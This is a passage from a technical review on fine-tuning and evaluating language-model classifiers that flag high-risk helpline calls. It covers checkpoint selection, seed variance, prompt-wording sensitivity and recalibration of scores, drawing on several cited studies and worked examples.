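| Scores of the positives | 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.999, 0.98, 0.02 |
| Scores of the negatives | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log loss | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Log loss after rescaling the logits | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The late checkpoint ranks the transcripts better because the lowest-scoring positive is now below one negative instead of two. Its log loss is worse because that positive now scores 0.02, which accounts for 3.91 of the total loss of 4.00. F1 is the same for both checkpoints because every score stays on the same side of 0.5.

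The last row shows the log loss after temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the constant that minimizes the loss. The constant is about 2 for the early checkpoint, whose scores were too moderate, and 0.37 for the late one, whose scores were too extreme. Scaling raises the late checkpoint's score of 0.02 to 0.19. After scaling, the late checkpoint has the lower log loss as well as the better ranking. A developer who stopped training based on the unscaled log loss would have kept the checkpoint with the worse ranking to avoid a calibration error that scaling largely corrects.

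The same divergence occurs in real training. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish BERT model trained on a limited set of labelled examples to detect stigmatising text about stuttering. Validation loss began to rise after the first few epochs, but validation macro-F1 did not worsen with it, so the researchers used macro-F1 to pick the checkpoint. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues compared when several measures reached their best values on 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows. On average, log loss did so first, Brier score later and accuracy late, with AUC in the middle.

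A measure that is good for picking a checkpoint afterwards can be bad for deciding when to end the training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small neural networks on 26 tables of data and a larger one on two image collections. They compared the checkpoint that each validation measure picked with the best checkpoint of the full run, judged by test performance. For the tables, with cross-entropy training and macro-F1 as the goal, the shortfalls at the 95th percentile (exceeded in only 5% of cases) were:

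| How the developer uses the validation set | Picking by validation macro-F1 | Picking by validation cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the end, then pick a checkpoint | 17% | 31% |
| Stop after 20 passes without improvement | 43% | 34% |

Macro-F1 was the better criterion for choosing a checkpoint from a completed run, but the worse one when it also determined when training stopped. This is probably because F1 changes only when a transcript's score crosses the threshold, so it can stay constant for a long time while the model is still improving. The experiments did not include language models or measure AUC or calibration, so the percentages may not apply to transcripts. But a fine-tuning run on 237 calls is short enough that a developer can easily train to the end and save every checkpoint.

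### Stopping on the loss after recalibration

Berta and colleagues split the loss into calibration error, which replacing the scores could remove, and refinement error, which would remain. When they trained an image classifier, the two errors reached their lowest points on validation data at different times, and the checkpoint with the lowest total loss minimized neither. Because a developer can reduce calibration error after training, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error alone.

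After each training pass, the developer fits temperature scaling on the validation set and records the loss after scaling. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling and applies temperature scaling to its scores. For a yes/no classifier, this rescaling doesn't affect the AUC because it keeps the transcripts in the same order.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets with two kinds of network. They trained each network for 300 epochs and repeated every run ten times. All results below are test results after temperature scaling, so they differ only in which checkpoint the rule selected.

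| Network and images | Log loss, stopping on log loss | Log loss, stopping on refinement | Accuracy, stopping on log loss | Accuracy, stopping on refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
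| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Stopping on refinement error lowers log loss by between 0 and about 4%, and accuracy hardly changes. On the larger tabular datasets, it also lowered log loss in most cases and often gave a better AUC than stopping on log loss.

The researchers also analysed a simplified case mathematically, a logistic regression that separates two bell-shaped groups of equal size. In this case, temperature scaling removes the calibration error completely, and the predicted gain from their rule reaches 25% in the most favourable settings. The calibration error reaches its minimum first if most features are about equally informative, but the refinement error can do so if a few good features are hidden among many poor ones. Training past the minimum of the log loss is therefore not always the right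 choice.

For a helpline, the main obstacle is the size of the validation set. The rule's advantage over stopping on log loss appeared only from about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation. On smaller datasets the results were too noisy to favour either rule. A fifth of the helpline's 237 training calls would be 47 calls, about 14 of them positive. The researchers warn that their rule can overfit a small validation set. For example, if a checkpoint puts all 47 calls on the right side of 0.5, the best constant is infinitely large and the remaining loss is zero. Their software avoids this by mixing a little of the 50:50 prediction into every score. When one label is more common than the other, the rescaling also needs a second number that shifts all the logits, and this too would have to be estimated with only about 14 positive calls.

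None of their experiments involved fine-tuning a language model. They cite a 2024 study that chose checkpoints by the loss after recalibration and found gains when training language models to follow instructions. However, far more data is available for that task than a helpline has.

### How lucky the best checkpoint is

The highest validation result is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints that all have the same true AUC, and measures each on a validation set as small as the helpline's test set, where the standard error is about 0.045. If the ten errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured AUC will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.07, above the true value.

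Checkpoints from one training run are similar models tested on the same transcripts, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of $\rho$ between these errors multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The correlation also makes it easier to tell a better checkpoint from a worse one, because much of the error cancels when the two are compared.

| Correlation between errors | How much too good the best of ten looks | Chance of picking the better of two checkpoints 0.02 apart |
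|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 84% |

Choosing a checkpoint does not bias the reported result if the developer chooses it on a validation set and then measures it on separate test transcripts. Any luck that helped that checkpoint score highest affects only the validation score. If the developer compares the checkpoints on the test set, as in the German crisis-chat study described earlier, the published AUC partly reflects that luck, and the test transcripts are no longer held out.

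### What the transcript studies did

Ma and colleagues trained every model for three passes through the training data and again for ten. They describe no validation set. Their main comparison uses ten passes for all models, which is better than picking the best length for each, but they don't say whether they chose ten before seeing the test results. If the two schedules were equally good, choosing the one that scored higher on the test set would raise the measured AUC by up to about 0.025.

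Their results also show that training can stop too soon. The smallest Qwen model found none of the high-risk calls in Arabic after three passes, or about 45 updates, and 28% of them after ten. The encoder CAMeLBERT flagged every high-risk call after three passes but was only 53% accurate. After ten, it found 82% of them and had an AUC of 0.72.

Saving a checkpoint after three passes of a ten-pass run would not have reproduced the three-pass run, because the team used a cosine schedule, which gradually reduces the size of the updates, usually to nearly zero by the end. Three passes into the longer run, the updates would still be at about 79% of their peak size. Developers should therefore choose the number of passes and the schedule together.

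Two studies by one research group on detecting dementia from speech picked checkpoints by validation F1. Taherinezhad and colleagues tried three adapter ranks, three dropout rates (the share of adapter inputs that training randomly switches off), three batch sizes, and 1 to 13 passes over the training data. If they tried every combination, they compared 351 candidates for each model on 50 validation speakers. One more correct answer changes F1 by about 0.02, so many of the candidates must have tied or nearly tied.

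They report that validation and test F1 were close for all the fine-tuned models, and conclude that the search caused little overfitting. The close scores support that conclusion but don't prove it, because the test speakers may have been easier to classify, which could hide a validation score that was too high. *LLMCARE* (Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) used sets of the same size from the same collection, and its BERT model had an AUC of 0.81 on the validation set and 0.90 on the test set.

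For prompting, validation F1 was a poor predictor of test F1. Taherinezhad and colleagues used validation F1 to choose how many examples to put in the prompt and who should write the explanations for them. The best prompt gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama model an F1 of 0.78 on the validation set, but no prompt of this kind gave it more than 0.66 on the test set.

In the other study, the validation set ranked three classifiers in exactly the wrong order:

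| Classifier | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 hand-made language features | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT and the features combined | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Zolnour and colleagues trained each classifier for 50 passes and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation F1, so each validation F1 is the best of 50. On the test set, the feature-based classifier's F1 fell by 14 points but its AUC fell by only 3. This suggests that it ranked the test speakers about as well as the validation speakers, and that the 0.5 threshold happened to suit the chosen checkpoint's scores on the validation speakers. The feature-based classifier had the lowest validation AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and it also came last on the test set.

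Choosing by F1 also does nothing to keep the scores calibrated. F1 counts a wrong answer the same at a score of 0.51 as at 0.999, so it does not favor the checkpoint with more moderate scores. Berta and colleagues found that stopping on accuracy, which has the same weakness, often gave a poor log loss on tabular data even after temperature scaling. Neither dementia study reports a calibration measure. Zolnour and colleagues show that adding artificial transcripts to the training set moved the scores away from 0.5, which they present as reduced uncertainty. But the AUC barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.896, so the model may only have become more confident.

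### Variation between random seeds

Training runs with the same data and settings produce different models when their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the starting values of the adapters and the order of the transcripts. A single run therefore shows only one of the possible results.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the text classifier RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18 points. Three runs near 85% and two near 50% would give about the same figures, so some runs probably failed to learn the task. On other tasks the standard deviation was below 0.3 points. Accuracy tended to vary more on tasks with smaller training sets, but the correlation was weak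 (−0.25).

Individual answers varied even when accuracy barely did. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions, which would be 3 of the helpline's 60 test calls. On a task about word meanings, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and two runs disagreed on 21% of the items. A caller's result can therefore depend on the seed even if the reported AUC does not.

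Both dementia studies report averages over five training seeds. In Taherinezhad and colleagues' study, the 95% intervals for answer-token training extended only 0.01 to 0.02 on each side of the average. In Zolnour and colleagues' study, the interval for BERT extended 4.5 points on each side, so a single run could easily have landed four points above or below the average.

These intervals show only how much the average would change with other seeds on the same 71 test speakers, not the full uncertainty. The Llama model with 8 billion weights classified 58 of the 71 correctly, and the small number of speakers alone gives that accuracy a margin of about 9 percentage points on each side.

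The intervals don't account for differences in how the model was trained either. MedAlpaca's F1 was only 0.06 after answer-token training in Taherinezhad and colleagues' study, but it reached 0.79 when Zolnour and colleagues fine-tuned it as a classifier on the same collection with different search settings. Both intervals were about 0.02 on each side.

### A procedure for a small dataset

With a few hundred transcripts, the safest course is to fix the number of passes and the learning-rate schedule in advance, based on published work or experiments with other data, and to report the result regardless. This leaves all 237 calls for training, but the fixed number of passes may be wrong for the model, as three was for the smallest Qwen.

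The researchers can choose the number of training passes from their own data by running five-fold cross-validation within the training calls, saving a checkpoint after every pass and averaging the five AUCs for each pass. This evaluates the models on about 71 positive calls instead of 14, which reduces the standard error of an AUC around 0.93 from about 0.05 to about 0.02. The researchers then pick the number of passes with the best average AUC, or keep the number they had planned if the differences are smaller than that error, and train a new model on all 237 calls for that many passes. A team without a separate test set can use nested cross-validation instead.

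AUC is a reasonable guide to choosing a checkpoint for a service that only needs to rank calls. A service that needs probabilities should choose the checkpoint with the lowest log loss after recalibration, and fit the recalibration on the scores from all five folds so that it uses more than 47 calls.

The team should then repeat the final training with several seeds and report the average AUC and its spread. Picking the seed with the best test result would again let luck affect the choice, which the procedure was meant to prevent. To deploy a single classifier, the team can choose one seed before testing or average the five models' logits for each call. The averaged classifier has its own AUC, so the team has to test it separately. The adapters are small and share one base model, so storage isn't a problem, but each call takes about five times as much computing.

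Before scoring the 60 test calls, the team should write down the number of passes, the formula for the score and the threshold. If they change the recipe after a disappointing result, those 60 calls become validation data, and they need new calls for the final test. A helpline still in service can collect these without extra labelling, because its operators already fill in the Columbia scale.

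## Prompt wording and the scores of a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned classifier reads an instruction together with each transcript, and that instruction may change after training. A helpline might add a definition of "high risk" to the question, or move the model to software that puts its own opening message before every prompt. Such changes usually shift the token probabilities, even though the task stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

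Suppose a classifier scores six calls, three of them positive, and the developer then tries three rewordings of the question.

| Call | Label | Original wording | Rewording A | Rewording B | Rewording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | no | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | no | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
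| 6 | no | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Flags at 0.5 | | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Rewording A adds 1 to the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits for every call. The calls stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the number of flags doubles and the average score rises from 0.40 to 0.59. Rewording B has the same AUC, average score and number of flags as the original, but call 3 is flagged instead of call 1. Rewording C ranks the calls less accurately, which lowers the AUC. A study that reported only the AUC would detect only the effect of C. Real rewordings usually combine all three kinds of change.

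### Why fine-tuning might help or hurt

During fine-tuning, every call usually comes with the same instruction. The instruction therefore can't help the model tell a positive call from a negative one, so the model has to learn the task from the transcripts and labels. Once it has, the wording of the prompt should matter less. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, where they trained models to draw random numbers from a stated probability distribution. They reworded the prompt in four ways, and the fine-tuned models did better with their worst wording than the original model did with its best.

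But training with a single instruction also gives a reason to expect the opposite. The training loss measures only the model's outputs after that instruction, so it doesn't constrain the outputs after any other. The model may learn to answer well with one exact template and behave unpredictably with others. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning often has this effect, and that even minor changes to the prompt can then significantly reduce performance.

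Prompt wording has a large influence even before fine-tuning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and compared the models' internal states. The states moved apart from layer to layer, whereas in an image classifier the states for pictures of the same kind of object become more alike. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the outputs became less sensitive to the template. They also found that the template usually affected the logits more than the question did. Their models were small and most of their questions were short, so an instruction may have less influence when it accompanies a 900-word transcript.

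### The same models before and after fine-tuning

The most direct test of the two expectations is Choi (2026), *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, in which models judged whether a passage answers a search query. The permitted answers were "Relevant" and "Irrelevant". Choi ranked the passages by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which gives the same order as the normalised yes/no score. Choi measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

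Choi fine-tuned each model with low-rank adapters on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using one fixed instruction per run, and repeated each run with three random seeds. One training instruction asked only whether the passage answers the query, while another was longer and defined relevance strictly. GPT-5.5 drafted paraphrases for testing, and Choi checked them manually and chose ten, none identical to a training instruction. Choi defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across these ten paraphrases.

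| Model | Sensitivity before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model was the most sensitive to prompt wording, and its nDCG@10 ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller Qwen models, and the confidence intervals for these reductions exclude zero.

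The 8-billion-weight Qwen model was already fairly stable. Its sensitivity to prompt wording fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the detailed one. Neither change is distinguishable from zero by itself, but the gap between them is (0.0103, interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it has the same sign for all three seeds. A third instruction, also stricter than the short one, gave almost the same gap. Gemma's gap was in the same direction, but its interval includes zero. Mistral's sensitivity hardly changed with either instruction.

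After training with the short instruction, the 8B model did better than the untuned model on each of the ten paraphrases, but after training with the detailed one, it did slightly worse than the untuned model on two. One was "Does the passage answer the query?", where nDCG@10 fell from 0.702 to 0.690, less than the variation between the three seeds. The paraphrases that Choi prints use the plain criterion of the short instruction, so the model trained on the detailed instruction's stricter definition may have faced a bigger change at test time. Three training instructions are too few to confirm this explanation.

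nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the passages, so this experiment can't detect a shift of all scores together. Choi's second experiment, on product search, used accuracy, which such a shift does affect. This time the two training instructions were also among the ten test wordings, so the published figures allow a comparison that Choi doesn't make. When the label with the higher probability counted as the answer, these were the gains in accuracy from fine-tuning the 8B model:

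| | Gain on the training wording | Average gain on the other nine wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with wording 1 | 5.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Trained with wording 10 | 2.7 points | 1.6 points |

Both models scored highest with the prompt wording used in their training, and the first lost more than two thirds of its gain when the wording changed. The differences are only a few points and have no confidence intervals, but they fit the view that what a model learns in fine-tuning is partly tied to the prompt template.

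The effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity also depended on how the answer was read. When the product-search model wrote its answer freely, its sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with one instruction and 0.0171 with the other. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers instead, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 and 0.0138, respectively. Badly formatted answers can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the free answers were valid. In the helpline study, Ma and colleagues took their yes/no decisions from the generated word and their AUC from the token probabilities, so a rewording could affect one more than the other.

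Choi's results don't show how the helpline models would behave, because Choi had over 40 times as many training examples and the best helpline models have 70 billion weights, far more than any model Choi tested. Ma and colleagues report results for only one wording per task.

### Prompts that leave out the task

Some of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have measured in untuned models comes from prompts that hardly describe the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on seven datasets. The minimal prompts contained the text to classify but no instruction and, for the three text-classification datasets, no list of permitted answers. The instruction prompts stated the task and the labels.

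On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied across the minimal prompts by 20 to 30 points on average, and across the instruction prompts by only 2 or 3. A likely reason is that the model simply continued the text after a minimal prompt, giving the answer words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. A classifier that divides one answer's probability by the sum of both still returns a score between 0 and 1, but it is comparing two answers that the model would almost never give.

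Prompts that gave the answer words more probability also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.76 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but only 0.53 and 0.34 for two others, one of which classified film reviews well despite giving the answer words low probability. Clear instructions did not always help, and on news articles they did worse than minimal prompts for every model. Adding two labelled examples per class improved results most consistently, especially with instruction-tuned models.

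For a fine-tuned classifier, the total probability of "yes" and "no" is a useful check on new prompt wording. If the total is close to 1 with the training wording but falls to 0.3 with a paraphrase, the paraphrase has moved the model away from the answer format it learned, and a change in its scores may have little to do with how it reads the transcript.

### Untuned models with complete instructions

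An untuned model's scores can vary with prompt wording even when the instructions are clear. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that read both images and text, without fine-tuning them, whether inputs were unsafe. Each of the 15 prompts defined the same two answers, U and S, and required one of them as the first token. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an input's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30. The models also misclassified the inputs with the most variable scores more often.

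The scores were also far too extreme. For every model on both benchmarks, a typical prompt gave confidence 17.5 to 33.7 points higher than accuracy and a worse log loss than a constant score of 0.5.

A standard deviation for each input doesn't distinguish a shift in all scores from a change in how the inputs rank, because both make an input's score vary. Other studies give some idea of each. According to Weng and colleagues, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that paraphrasing the moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 points. This is a shift in how readily a model flags, since the general direction of the errors stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variation in results for single examples came from the interaction between wording and example.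 A given wording was rarely the best or worst for all examples, so a prompt that does well on average can still be the wrong one for a particular call.

In a study of medical records, prompt wording changed both the ranking and the number of flags. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave Qwen3-8B, also without fine-tuning, the discharge summaries of patients with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each would survive 90 days. One prompt, taken from earlier work, asked for POSITIVE or NEGATIVE without explaining the words. The other explained that NEGATIVE meant the patient was unlikely to survive, and named factors to consider.

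| Prompt | Average AUC | Share predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Explained wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Explained wording, five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Explained wording, five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |

In fact, 16% of the patients died. The better explanation raised the AUC by 0.03 and halved the predicted deaths. The last two rows show results for the popular technique of adding the summaries and outcomes of five earlier patients to the prompt. This raised accuracy, which had made the technique attractive, but it lowered the AUC, and similar patients helped hardly more than random ones. The examples mostly made the model predict death less often, and predicting that everyone would survive was 83.6% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy with either similar or random examples.

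Zhan and colleagues found that the model leaned towards predicting death for a new patient when more of the five example patients in the prompt had died, even when those five were chosen at random. A larger model lost ranking quality in the same way. A better method of finding similar patients recovered about half of the loss.

The model's internal state seems to have kept most of the information about the patient. On development data, the model's answer had an AUC of 0.795 when the prompt included five similar patients, while a simple classifier that Zhan and colleagues trained on the model's internal state reached 0.845. The comparison isn't clean because the internal state also contains the examples, but it suggests that the prompt changed how the model used the information about the patient more than it changed the information itself. Fine-tuning could in principle correct how the model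 uses that information.

In the helpline study, Ma and colleagues gave the tuned and untuned models the same prompt. This is fair, but untuned models depend heavily on the prompt, so a better question might have raised their scores. Fine-tuning raised the English Llama's AUC by 0.071, while better wording alone raised Qwen3-8B's by 0.03 on the cancer records. Part of Llama's gain could therefore be due to a poorly chosen question that lowered the untuned model's score.

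### A paraphrase test for a validation study

A team can measure how sensitive a finished classifier is to prompt wording without further training by writing, say, ten versions of the instruction and scoring every held-out transcript with each. For the helpline's test set, this takes 600 runs of the model.

The team should write the paraphrases before scoring anything and publish them. The set should include the training wording and any wording the service might realistically use, including a changed system message. Every paraphrase should use the same answer words and the same definition of the label. "Did the caller mention a method, an intent or a plan?" is not a paraphrase of "Is this caller at high risk?" because it states the rule behind the label, which the model would otherwise have to infer. A team that wants to measure the effect of adding a definition should test that separately.

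The test should also cover small technical details, such as where the answer word appears in the reply. In the cancer study, Qwen3-8B always put a quotation mark or a formatting symbol before the answer word, so Zhan and colleagues read the probabilities one or more tokens later. Software that always reads the first token would have taken the score from the wrong position.

To separate a shift of all scores from calls changing places, the team can convert each score to its logit and split it into parts:

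$$z_{ik} = a_i + s_k + e_{ik}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the logit of call $i$ under wording $k$, $a_i$ is the average logit for that call over all wordings, $s_k$ is the average shift in the logits under wording $k$, and $e_{ik}$ is the remainder. In the example of six calls, rewording A differs from the original only in $s_k$, which is 1 higher, and rewording B differs only in $e_{ik}$. A large $s_k$ means the service needs a new threshold when it changes the prompt. If $e_{ik}$ is large, no threshold will restore the old decisions.

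The report should then give the spread and the worst value of three results across the wordings. The first is the AUC, which shows whether the classifier still ranks high-risk calls above the others. The second is calibration, for which the Brier score and the gap between the average score and the prevalence are better than a binned error, which is too noisy on 60 calls. The third is which calls the classifier flags at the threshold the team chose with the training wording, including how many positive calls it misses. A supervisor would learn more from "flagged between 12 and 17 of the 18 high-risk calls, depending on the wording" than from a range of AUCs.

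The team should also count the calls whose decision changes, because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a paraphrase that changes 3 of the 60 decisions is no worse than retraining the model with another random seed.

With so few calls, the spread of the AUC across wordings is uncertain. Choi resampled the queries, keeping all the results for each query together. The same bootstrap works for calls, and it gives an interval for the spread that accounts for every wording having scored the same callers.

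### Averaging, varied training and choosing a prompt

If the scores depend on the wording, a developer can average them over several wordings. Suppose a positive call scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 under three prompts. The three log losses average 0.95, while the average score, 0.55, has a log loss of 0.60. The loss of the average score can never exceed the average loss, so averaging protects against choosing a bad prompt by chance.

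Weng and colleagues found that the average score over 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt for 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though they had picked that prompt with the test labels. Averaging over a typical set of three prompts achieved 60% of the improvement from using all 15. But averaging can't remove an error that all the prompts share. On the second benchmark, the average had a worse log loss than a constant score for five of the seven models.

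The case for averaging scores over several prompt wordings is weaker for a fine-tuned model. Choi's product-search models did best on the wording they were trained with, and averaging in nine unfamiliar wordings might lower their accuracy. It is simpler to keep the exact training wording, including the spaces and the system message, and treat it as part of the classifier.

A developer who expects the prompt wording to change can vary it during training. Wei and colleagues build a set of prompts, sample from it at random during fine-tuning, and report that the resulting models also perform well on prompts outside that set. This would take the helpline almost no extra work, since a model that reads each call ten times in training could read it with ten different instructions.

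In Sadrieh's comparison, training on several phrasings raised average performance but did not reliably reduce the variation for single examples. The updates from different phrasings partly cancelled each other, and 57% of the weights were pushed in opposite directions by at least two phrasings. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the weights nearly halved the variation with little loss of accuracy, but only when Sadrieh trained all the weights. The helpline uses low-rank adapters instead, so this result may not apply there.

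Picking the prompt wording that does best on the test transcripts inflates the reported result, just as picking a checkpoint on those transcripts does. The team should choose one main wording in advance, normally the one used in training, and report results for the others as a test of robustness.

Choosing a prompt on separate labelled data avoids that bias but can still select a poor one. Weng and colleagues picked a prompt for each model by its log loss on 8,109 labelled training examples. For two of the seven models, the winning prompt had an AUC below chance on those examples (0.43 and 0.37). It won because its wrong answers were less confident than those of the other prompts, so a developer who selects by log loss should also check the AUC.

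Choosing a training instruction for a fine-tuned model takes more computation, because each candidate needs its own training run. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) describes such an experiment, with 21 equivalent instructions and 21 fine-tuned models. A helpline could compare instructions by cross-validation within its 237 training calls, but the differences between good instructions would probably be smaller than the error of the estimates.

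## From a score to a decision: recalibration, prevalence and thresholds

After choosing a model, a checkpoint and a prompt, a service still has to decide which calls to act on. To do this, it needs scores that match observed frequencies, an estimate of how common high-risk calls are among the calls it receives, and a threshold that reflects how much worse it is to fail to identify a high-risk caller than to review a call unnecessarily.

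### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration means fitting a function that turns each score into a more accurate probability, without changing the model. The developer fits the function on labelled transcripts that the model did not train on, because a model that has memorised its training transcripts gives them more extreme scores than it gives new ones.

Temperature scaling, which came up in the discussion of checkpoints, fits a single number $T$:

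$$\text{logit}(q) = \frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $q$ the new one. A $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 moves them away from it. No score can cross 0.5, which is a serious limit when the outcome is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 40% of those with a score of 0.90 were positive, as were 4.7% of those with a score of 0.02. The best temperature, about 1.65, changes these scores to 0.79 and 0.09, which are still about twice the observed frequencies.

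Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$\text{logit}(q) = a \times \text{logit}(s) + b$$

This is the regression that gives the calibration slope, but here the developer uses it to adjust the scores rather than evaluate them. With $a = 0.43$ and $b = -1.34$, the scores in the example become 0.40 and 0.047, which match the observed frequencies.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. The developer sorts the transcripts by score, treats each as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring one has the larger share of positives, until the shares never fall as the scores rise. Each group's share becomes its new score. Suppose six transcripts, from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The third and fourth merge, and the new scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*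 (2025) describes the method as more powerful than Platt scaling but more prone to overfitting. In the example, two transcripts are enough to produce a score of exactly 1, and a single new negative transcript with that score would make the log loss infinite.

Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) does not change the AUC. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can move the AUC slightly in either direction. Holding back labelled data for the fit usually lowers the AUC more. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, set aside 30% of the training data to recalibrate tree-based models, and their average AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848. Liu calls the loss negligible, but bases this on a comparison with a different model, trained without artificial examples, whose AUC was 0.850.

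*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For yes/no tasks, Platt scaling and two closely related methods had the best average results. The gains were large for image classifiers and small for conventional models on tabular data. Platt scaling worked well only on logits; applying it directly to probabilities, as a popular software library does, made the conventional models' probabilities worse. The benchmark includes no language models, so the ranking may not hold for them.

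Isotonic regression did less well there, and a related set of 2,184 yes/no experiments in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) suggests a reason. In those experiments, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, about as much as Platt scaling did, but it worsened the log loss by 0.09, presumably because it produced scores of 0 and 1. But in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which customers will leave a phone company, isotonic regression was best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed on models whose scores clustered near 0 and 1 because their developers had given the rarer class extra weight.

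For a helpline, the shortage of labels matters more than the choice of method. In the earlier binned-error example, the model was perfectly calibrated, with scores between 0.05 and 0.80. Estimating only the shift $b$ for that model from 60 calls would give a standard error of about 0.35, so a score that should be 0.30 could come out anywhere between 0.18 and 0.46. With 237 calls, scored by cross-validation, the range would be 0.23 to 0.38. Estimating $a$ as well would widen the range. Isotonic regression on so few calls would mostly fit noise.

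### The cancer-trial forecasts before and after

Fezzi's audit of language models that forecast whether cancer trials would be completed includes a clear case of recalibration working. Fezzi rescored the forecasts on a stricter label, which kept the completed trials but included stopped trials only if their sponsors had cited a lack of efficacy. Of the remaining 541 trials, 94.1% were completed. A constant forecast equal to the completion rate of older trials had a Brier score of 0.057.

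| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score, raw | Brier score, after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.931 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.910 | 0.095 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.886 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.763 | 0.201 | 0.055 |
| Constant | 0.500 | 0.057 | |

None of the four raw forecasts beat the constant forecast, but all four did after Platt scaling. The models already underestimated completion on the original label, where 75% of trials finished. The stricter label raised that share to 94% while the forecasts stayed the same, so they underestimated completion by even more. Shifting the logits is the natural way to correct this kind of error.

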